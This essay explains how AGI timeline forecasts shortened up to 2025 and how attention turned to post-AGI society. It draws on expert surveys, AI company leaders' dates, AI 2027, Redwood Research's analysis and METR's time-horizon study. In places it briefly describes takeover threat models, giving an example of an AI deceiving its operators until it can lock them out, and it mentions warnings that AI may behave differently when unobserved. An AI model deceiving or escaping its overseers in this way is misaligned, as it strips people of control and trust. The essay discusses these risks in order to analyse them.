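# Shortened AGI timelines and attention to post-AGI society in 2025

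## AGI forecasts and ideas about life after AGI before 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. In 2025 the heads of several leading AI companies said AGI was only a few years away. That year, researchers, companies and some governments also began to plan for post-AGI society, meaning the economy, politics and culture that would exist after AGI. Much of the shortening in forecasts had come earlier, between 2018 and 2024. A small literature on life after AGI also existed by then, though much of it assumed that the hard questions could be left for later.

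### Basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, as chess programs already are at chess. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2040." Takeoff is the period from AGI, or from full automation of AI research, to superintelligence. If AI took over all AI research in January 2030 and superintelligence followed that December, takeoff would have lasted eleven months.

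A working technology can take years after its invention to spread through firms, states and daily life, a process called diffusion. American factories did not get most of their power from electric motors until roughly four decades after the first power stations opened in the 1880s. Forecasting when AGI will arrive is therefore different from forecasting when most people will lose their jobs to it.

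People who worry about AGI also disagree about how it would go wrong. In a takeover threat model, misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their makers did not intend) seize power against human wishes. For example, an AI that runs a country's weapons might deceive its operators until it can lock them out. In a structural threat model, the harm comes from incentives, competition and institutions, and can happen without any AI plotting against people. If every firm replaced its staff with obedient AI because its rivals did, most people could lose their income and then their say in politics.

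### The most likely year and the median

Two dates can summarise the same timeline and lie years apart. The median date is the one by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance of the milestone. The modal year is the single year that the forecaster thinks most likely. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2025:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the year's end |
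| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 14% | 24% |
| 2028 | 11% | 35% |
| 2029 | 8% | 43% |
| 2030 | 6% | 49% |
| 2031 | 5% | 54% |
| 2032–2040 | 22% | 76% |
| After 2040, or never | 24% | – |

The mode is 2027 because its 14% probability, though low, is the highest of any year. The running total doesn't pass 50% until 2031, so the median is four years later. Someone who holds this view can therefore consistently say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030. This lopsided shape should be expected, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but obstacles can delay it for decades, creating a long tail of later years that pulls the median past the mode.

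The difference between the median and the mode has caused confusion. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely, though he granted that whether this meant the median or the mode was debatable. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later published new estimates. It complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the scenario's modal year with a new median and so overstated how much its forecasts had changed.

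### How forecasts moved up to December 2024

The same post gives the median forecasts of two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, year by year. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and later led the work on AI 2027. Lifland had a background in forecasting, and for a long time his dates were much later than Kokotajlo's.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
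| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |

The early entries are less reliable than they look. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the 2070 median is a guess at what that implied. The figure for early 2020 is a similar guess based on a 40% chance. His November 2020 statement was about a "point of no return", which need not coincide with AGI, so part of the apparent twenty-year drop during 2020 may come from the change of question. That can't explain the whole drop, because by August 2021 he was giving 2029 as his median for AI itself. Lifland's 2060 was for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as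 the industrial revolution did. He had borrowed the forecast, which gave at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines, reasoning that people who go into AI safety are selected for believing them. In July 2022 he shortened his timeline by ten years after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions). By January 2024 he had shortened it by another twelve, and he thinks this was probably because of GPT-4 and other progress that came faster than he had expected. He shortened it again in mid-2024, and mainly remembers spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines, an influence he had been guarding against in 2021. He last moved his forecast, to 2032, because of early versions of a forecasting model and higher scores than he had expected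 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering.

The two series are not independent evidence, since the two men worked together. Kokotajlo's track record does give his forecasts some weight. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast, and the blog Astral Codex Ten judged in *Introducing AI 2027* that most of it had come true. Two of the misses it lists were events he forecast too late. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

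AI researchers' forecasts in surveys changed later and by less than other forecasts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported on experts polled in 2012 and 2013, whose median estimate gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. A 2016 survey put the date at 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 2060 from a survey in late 2019. Among a group who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change too small to mean much given the sample size. For most of a decade, the typical researcher continued to expect human-level AI around the middle of the century or a little after.

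The break falls between two surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Both asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The instructions ended with "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the question excluded how long the technology would take to spread. This milestone is stricter than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

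The first survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), contacted about 4,271 authors from two machine learning conferences between June and August 2022 and received 738 replies, some of them partial. Its 50% date was 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060. The second, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers from six venues in October 2023, of whom 1,714 answered this question. Its 50% date was 2047. The forecast had moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, then came forward by thirteen years in about fourteen months, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

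The researchers collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each person, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged everyone's curves to get a single date. The result depends heavily on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually ten, twenty and fifty years. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34 years away, a bigger difference than the whole shift between surveys. Other respondents were asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, which ought to be nearly the same question, but their 50% date was 2116 (down from 2164). Grace and her co-authors could not explain the gap of about seventy years.

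I would not conclude that the surveys are worthless, but 2047 deserves little trust as a date.

The direction of the change is more certain. Even the group that gave later answers forecast 34 years, compared with 37 in the combined 2022 forecast. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the shift was statistically significant among people who got the fixed-probability form. Only 15% of those contacted took part, though most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Near-term forecasts moved much less. Across 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, the average 50% date moved one year earlier.

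Most of the shortening in these records happened before 2025. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by 43 years between 2018 and December 2022, then stayed the same for two years. Lifland's had moved earlier by 28 years by the end of 2024. During 2025 both men changed their dates by a few years at most, and their dates were later at the end of the year than at the start. If shorter timelines caused the new attention to post-AGI society, they did so after a delay, or by reaching people who had not held them before. The forecast dates also got closer simply because time passed. A median of 2027 was more than four years away in December 2022 and about two and a half years away in January 2025.

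The 2023 survey also found widespread concern about AI's social and political effects among researchers whose even-odds date was still 2047. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme", and 71% did so for AI that worsens economic inequality. Neither scenario requires AI to escape human control. Respondents rated taking actions to attain power the least likely of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Still, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent. Another group gave a 5% chance of extinction from AI advances of any kind. Taken together, the two numbers are inconsistent, since the broader question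 received the lower estimate.

### Life after AGI, for later

*Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set the agenda for discussion of AGI. Most of the book concerns how a superintelligent system might arise and how people could keep control of it. One chapter considers a world of many competing AI systems, where human wages collapse and people live on capital if they own any. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that the technical and political problems have been solved, and asks what people would do with their lives when machines do every useful thing better. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the benefits AI could bring if its development goes well in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

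The economist Robin Hanson went into far more social detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems" are computer emulations of particular human brains. Because people can copy them cheaply, their wages fall to roughly the cost of running them. The economy doubles every month or so, and ordinary humans who have investments retire on them. Because ems inherit human psychology, Hanson could use standard economics and sociology to work out their cities, careers and love affairs. Nobody knew what goals AI built some other way would have, so a writer had to settle that question first or assume it away.

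*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The amount owed depends on a firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. A firm owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. In the paper's example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in a year when gross world product is $268 trillion would owe $488 billion, which is 1% of the $2.412 trillion in the second bracket plus 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the third.

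They wanted to prevent a structural harm in which profits go to a very few owners while many people lose their work, even though no AI misbehaves. They partly accepted the objection that governments should simply tax such profits, but answered that a clause needs the consent of individual firms rather than political majorities, and can send money across borders. They also conceded that a firm might break its promise and that the clause alone could not prevent this.

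"The Windfall Clause" sets its example in 2060, a year taken from researchers' forecasts. Assuming a 1% chance of windfall profits and a discount rate of 10% a year, it estimates the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in present value, compared with the $414 million given by the largest corporate donor of 2015. If the same windfall came in 2030, the cost would be about seventeen times higher, even if the firm's chances stayed at 1%. Shorter timelines therefore make such a promise more urgent but also harder to get, because signing becomes much less attractive to the firm.

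The philosopher William MacAskill made the most explicit argument for waiting. He proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from extinction, works out what is of value before it does anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his interviews on the subject. He suggests in one that the period might last tens of thousands of years, and in another perhaps a million. When it comes to where society ought to be going, he says "the key thing is to punt it". He would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then build a society that keeps its options open, and only then decide. Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, made the long reflection part of the plan in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes that plan. Humanity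 would reach a state where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, hold the long reflection, and then achieve its potential.

There were decent reasons to put alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend) before planning for society after AGI. If misaligned AI took over, plans for a fair economy would be useless, so everything else seemed to depend on alignment. People after AGI would also know more and would have AI to help them think. MacAskill expected AI systems to do moral philosophy and offer arguments while humans made the judgments, and he thought it reckless to tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and then do it. People who are unsure about morality have good reason to leave the choice to better-informed successors. Because AGI was expected around 2060, putting off these questions also did little harm.

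The weak point is the assumption that the questions will still be open afterwards. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, pointed out that if careful and modest people end up in control, most bad futures have already been avoided. The danger is that events pass a point of no return without such deliberation, in which case, he wrote, "later" may be too late. Safety measures could themselves settle the questions, for instance if preventing catastrophe required a world police force that nobody could later dismantle. This objection does not depend on short timelines, but they strengthen it, because a fast transition leaves less time to notice that a choice is becoming permanent. MacAskill came to hold a similar view. Forethought's March 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he co-authored, lists work to begin early, including rules on the rights of digital beings and on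 property in space.

### Near AGI as a security matter

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, brought the prospect of near-term AGI to the attention of a Washington audience. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", defining AGI roughly as AI that could do any remote job. He had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted, so he stood to gain if people believed him.

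He extrapolated from recent trends. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added the equivalent of about another half. Together they amounted to a tenfold increase each year, or ten thousandfold over four years. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-schooler, and he expected another jump of the same size by 2027. Hundreds of millions of AGIs would then automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Researchers in the 2023 survey were far more doubtful about such a takeoff. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

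He drew from this a plan for a state at risk. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that superintelligence will exist by 2030. He argues that private firms cannot keep their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of a weapon that might be enough for a coup. The second argument reflects a worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control of a society through its command of AI. He also includes rogue superintelligence among the several things the project must prevent.

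Trent Kannegieter replied to Aschenbrenner that August in *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published on the legal and security site Lawfare. He doubted that models could reason, that training data would last, and that anyone would fix "hallucinations", models' confident false statements. As evidence he cited failures at multiplying five-digit numbers and a best score of 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, but later models have surpassed both results. His policy argument has held up better. He argued that leaders who believe a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, from nationalising the companies to shutting out foreign researchers, whereas even one more decade would allow for safety research and some diplomacy. To show how far Aschenbrenner stood from other experts, he cited the AI Impacts survey's date for full automation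 of labour, in the 2100s, but left out its date of 2047 for all tasks.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the claim that Aschenbrenner's essay only describes what is coming. It argues that telling a government it is in a race for survival helps to start that race, and crowds out the alternative of treating AI as a danger that all countries share. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he also urges that the project start early, which makes the critique's reading hard to dismiss.

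Leopold Aschenbrenner briefly discusses life after AGI in *The Project*. He writes that once "the initial peril has passed", companies will develop civilian uses, much as Boeing went from bombers to airliners, and that America should offer to share the peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence projects. He expects AI to start automating software engineering and other cognitive jobs widely by 2027 or 2028, but he does not discuss what the people who held those jobs would live on.

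## What AI company leaders forecast in early 2025

Between September 2024 and April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each gave dates for AGI or something close to it. Some of the dates were close to earlier forecasts, but the speakers mostly sounded more confident than before. Anthropic also included its forecast in a formal submission to the White House.

| When | Who | Milestone | Forecast |
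| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Altman (OpenAI) | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days", so about 2030–2032 |
| October 2024 | Amodei (Anthropic) | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026, or much later |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two or three years, so 2027–2028 |
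| January 2025 | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Three to five years, so 2028–2030 |
| February 2025 | Amodei | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | Five to ten years, so 2030–2035 |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind researchers | "Exceptional AGI" | Plausible by 2030 |

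### Altman and Hassabis

Sam Altman said superintelligence could be a "few thousand days" away, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. In November 2024, he told Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, "We basically know what to go do" to reach AGI (quoted by Lockwood). Altman went a little further in *Reflections*, posted on his blog on 5 January 2025, writing that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and that the company was beginning to turn towards superintelligence.

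VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that the post gives no date for AGI. Altman gave a timeframe in a Bloomberg interview, also covered by TIME, saying that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks after the post, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations "100x" because hints from OpenAI staff about new models had started rumours that the company already had AGI.

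Demis Hassabis had been making similar forecasts for years. In May 2023 he said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023). In January 2025 he predicted it would take three to five years, but by March he was saying five to ten, as Browne (2025) reported in *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*. The two ranges overlap only at 2030, so neither looks like the output of a careful model. In January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade (Fortune, 2026).

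In a January interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2025), Hassabis said that AI models still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and complained that they were strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. His test for AGI was whether it could invent a game like Go, which AI could already play better than any human, or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. He thought current systems were a long way from that.

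### Google DeepMind's safety paper

Google DeepMind's firmest-sounding date came from its researchers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030. They meant "Exceptional AGI", which matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The company's own summary, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), used a lower bar, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and said such AI could arrive "within the coming years". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then presented the 2030 date as a prediction rather than a possibility in the headline of his newsletter *Import AI 407* (Clark, 2025), "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030".

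Shah and his co-authors collected other people's forecasts rather than making their own. They included a well-known 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the median date for transformative AI at 2052 and moved it to 2040 two years later. They also listed failed predictions, such as Herbert Simon's claim in 1960 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. They concluded that nobody can rule out a wide range of dates, including early ones. According to Fortune (2025), one co-author, Shane Legg, has kept the same median estimate, 2028, for decades.

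Because AGI might arrive by 2030, the paper favors an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that a developer could add to existing training methods at short notice, and leaves out slower foundational research. It also leaves out structural risks, on the separate ground that an AI developer can do little about harms that call for new norms or institutions. The paper therefore concentrates on misuse and on misalignment, in which AI acts against its developers, rather than on planning for the economy or the state.

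### Amodei's dates and "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei gave the earliest dates, and Anthropic's wording grew firmer as it repeated them. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, described a far more capable system, which Amodei called "powerful AI" because he dislikes the term AGI. He wrote that it could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. His statement for Anthropic on the Paris AI summit in February 2025 gave the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

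Anthropic (2025) told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and, more confidently, that it "will be built during this Administration". In a blog summary, Anthropic went further and wrote "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027, citing *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had said only that 2026 was possible. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, pointed out the mismatch in a late-2025 analysis, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

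The submission lists four properties of powerful AI:

1. Its intellect matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
2. It can use everything a person doing digital work uses: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and web browser. An employer could give it an existing job without rebuilding any software around it.
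3. It can reason through a complex task for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. Nobody has to cut the job into small prompts and check each one.
4. It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. It has no body, but it could run experiments and parts of a factory.

People who work from home do their jobs with the second and third abilities and ordinary intelligence. AI with the first three abilities could therefore do most remote jobs, although the submission doesn't say so. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the computers that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or together. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people who never slept. The submission keeps the phrase "a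 country of geniuses in a datacenter" but leaves out the millions of copies, without which the phrase makes little sense.

Amodei thought other limits would keep such a country from changing everything at once. His essay covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives and borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps less where something else limits progress. The possible limits he lists are the speed of cells and machines, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and physics. He was most hopeful about biology. He guessed that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or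 more.

The Paris statement warned that this could be "the largest change to the global labor market in human history". Anthropic's economic requests to the White House were small by comparison. It asked the government to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey and the Annual Business Survey, and to track how spending on computing relates to growth. It also asked for a study of how AI might change the tax base, which matters because the United States raises most of its federal revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls. These requests would help the government measure the change but would not provide money to people who lost jobs to it. The requests on security and infrastructure were much more concrete, including 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and tighter limits on chip sales to China.

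### Testing the early-2027 forecast

Redwood Research estimated the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic had not given a probability for its own forecast, so Redwood assumed that the company meant roughly even odds. Redwood then turned the definition of powerful AI into three observable capabilities. The AI should be able to automate AI research and development more or less completely. In most scientific fields, it should be able to take over nearly all of the research at a given company that people can do remotely. It should also be able to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though perhaps not all at once, because there might not be enough computers. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

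Waiting until then is not much use to anyone who has to plan, so Redwood worked backwards to find what should happen first. It borrowed the sequence of events in the scenario AI 2027, which reaches a comparable level of AI in September 2027. In October 2025 real systems seemed about four months behind the scenario, roughly where it had placed them in June. Anthropic's forecast therefore squeezed some 27 months of the scenario's progress into 17, or around 60% of the time. That gave these milestones:

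| Date | Speed-up of research engineers at an AI company | What AI can do there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3 times | Half of the engineering tasks that take a person about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
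| December 2026 | – | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Redwood itself expected the March 2026 row to describe December 2026. Its main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and measures their time horizon, the length of software task they complete half the time. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. Redwood halved this to eight hours, or one working day, because it guessed that work inside a company is messier than METR's test tasks.

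Completing multi-month tasks would also not be enough for AI to fully automate engineering. METR compares AI with good engineers, while full automation requires AI to beat the best ones at their hardest problems. Redwood also expected AI to pick up some awkward skills last. It estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because progress also depends on other inputs. Redwood thought that even if AI had automated all engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not.

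Redwood took one counterargument fairly seriously. In eighteen months, AI had gone from barely being able to do software engineering as an agent to being decent at it, so another eighteen months might be enough. According to this argument, the trend line was too short to rule that out and might have fit the data by chance. Redwood agreed that this should widen the uncertainty. It found the possibility of a sudden breakthrough less persuasive, because breakthroughs big enough to break the trend had come perhaps once in ten years.

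Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He made this forecast in March 2025, the month of his talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Redwood judged, with some caveats, that this had not happened by the deadline, and that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure anyway. Anthropic's staff reported being only 20% to 40% faster at a time when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed.

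Forecasters shortened their dates again during 2026, so the 6% should be read as an estimate based on the trends in late 2025. Amodei's date had moved slightly later by then. In a 2026 essay, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the regular gains from more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". Redwood and Anthropic disagreed less than the 6% and 50% figures imply. Redwood also considered AI at least this capable plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and it thought society was "massively underpreparing".

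### How the forecasts reached the public

Two New York Times pieces in March 2025 brought these dates to a much larger audience. In one, Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. Klein said in his introduction that people from AI companies and from government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive. He said they had once expected it in five to fifteen years and now expected it in two or three, within Trump's second term. Klein pressed Buchanan on what the government should do about lost jobs, and Buchanan offered no worked-out plan. The exchange is some of the better evidence that shorter timelines drew attention to life after AGI, because the early date made Klein's question urgent.

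Ten days later the Times' technology columnist, Kevin Roose, told readers that powerful AI was coming and that they were not ready for it. He predicted that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. A company could make that claim without having built AGI, so his forecast could come true even if Anthropic's failed. He argued that the people closest to the technology were worried, that the models kept improving, and that preparing too early would do little harm. Both journalists relied heavily on people in or near the companies, so the same date from a chief executive, a former official and a columnist did not amount to three independent estimates.

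When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, and praised the sections on infrastructure, federal use of AI, testing and security. This overlap doesn't show that anyone in the administration had accepted Anthropic's forecast of a "country of geniuses" by 2027, because officials could want more power stations and better security for other reasons.

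### Hype, definitions and the researchers' survey

Company leaders profit if investors believe AGI is near. Amodei raised this problem in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explained that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. Clark complained that some people took even warnings about misaligned AI for "galaxy brained marketing", and compared the warnings to a carmaker announcing that its trucks speed when they think nobody is watching. Few industries advertise this way, but warning that a product is dangerously powerful still tells investors that it is powerful, and Clark has the same financial interest as Amodei. That interest is a good reason to give the leaders' forecasts less weight and to look at forecasters who don't sell AI. Redwood's dates, for example, were later than Anthropic's, though still early compared with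 any survey taken before 2025.

Anthropic's submission gives critics stronger evidence. It proposes that the government find every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work. Anthropic sells AI that does this. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, made the general argument in its June 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It said that invoking AGI shuts down other arguments, because complaints about energy use, working conditions or the market power of a few firms look petty next to a technology that is supposed to transform everything. Anthropic's submission also says developers should have to test their systems if evidence shows critical security risks, which a firm that only wanted to escape oversight would be unlikely to request. But AI Now's point about priorities still holds, because the requests that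 would help Anthropic's business were specific, while the ones about workers mostly concerned surveys.

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves's 2025 paper on "deep hype" looks at the pattern over a longer period. He argues that stories about a technology that doesn't exist yet make it seem desirable and urgent, attract venture capital, and make regulation look obsolete next to private innovation. This plausibly explains why talk of AGI spreads and attracts money, but it would apply equally well if AGI were three years away or thirty. It fits vague promises better than it fits a forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, which people can check by the middle of that year.

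Some of the statements were vague. Fortune reported that experts considered AGI too ill-defined to evaluate, and Altman's usage supports their view. OpenAI had long defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, Altman called it "a weakly defined term" and described a system that tackles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Many fields could cover much less than most paid work, so OpenAI could meet the second description years before the first. The criticism applies less to Google DeepMind's 99th-percentile threshold or to Anthropic's four properties, which Redwood turned into something testable.

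In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey whose results seemed to conflict with the companies' forecasts. Of the 475 people surveyed, about two-thirds of them academics, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question gave no date and asked about only one method, though journalists often quoted the figure as a rejection of short timelines. Shah and colleagues counted new algorithms and tool use as part of the current approach, along with more computing power and data, so a respondent could doubt scaling alone and still agree with them that AGI by 2030 was plausible. Hassabis might also have given the majority answer, since he had listed abilities that AI still lacked.

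In the same survey, 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the systems, and 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it.

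## How AI 2027 dated superintelligence, and the objections

Company leaders mostly gave dates for AGI without showing how they had reached them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), released on 3 April 2025, included the calculations behind its date. The scenario describes how OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Supplements forecast computing power, timelines, takeoff, the AI's goals and security, and Kokotajlo and colleagues also released the code for their simulations. This let critics check the calculations, and they found several mistakes. *AI 2027* still makes a reasonable case that nobody should have ruled out 2027, but its calculations don't show that the date was likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues had picked the year before they built the model.

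### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and the three worked on nearly every part of the story. Romeo Dean, working part-time, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland told AXRP probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success. Alexander also writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, so the favourable verdict there on Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast came from a co-author.

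The AI Futures Project team began AI 2027 with the present, asked "what would happen next", wrote a few months of story, and asked again until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over, many times. They finished an ending in which the companies keep racing before they wrote a more hopeful one. The team says it also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, with hundreds of participants. It says hundreds of people reviewed the text, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts of it.

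Lifland described a flaw in this way of writing. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it will more likely than not happen within two years, but a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. Lifland and his coauthors tried to correct for this, but he thinks they probably still included too few surprises.

Dean's computing figures were ready early and went straight into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, by which time moving events to 2028 would have meant rewriting much of the draft. The takeoff forecast helped to space out the milestones. Otherwise, Lifland said, the two forecasts served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

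The date came from Kokotajlo's view in early 2024 that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require planning and noticing one's own mistakes. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. On trend, AI would also reach the top score on every benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027.

### METR's time-horizon study

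*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) based its timeline model mainly on a study METR published in March 2025, weeks before the scenario. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimated times for some tasks that nobody had done. It then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the time a human needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

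Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. A model's 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. Between 2019 and 2025, 50% horizons doubled roughly every seven months. From 2024 onwards they doubled every three and a half months, but the faster rate is based on only a few models.

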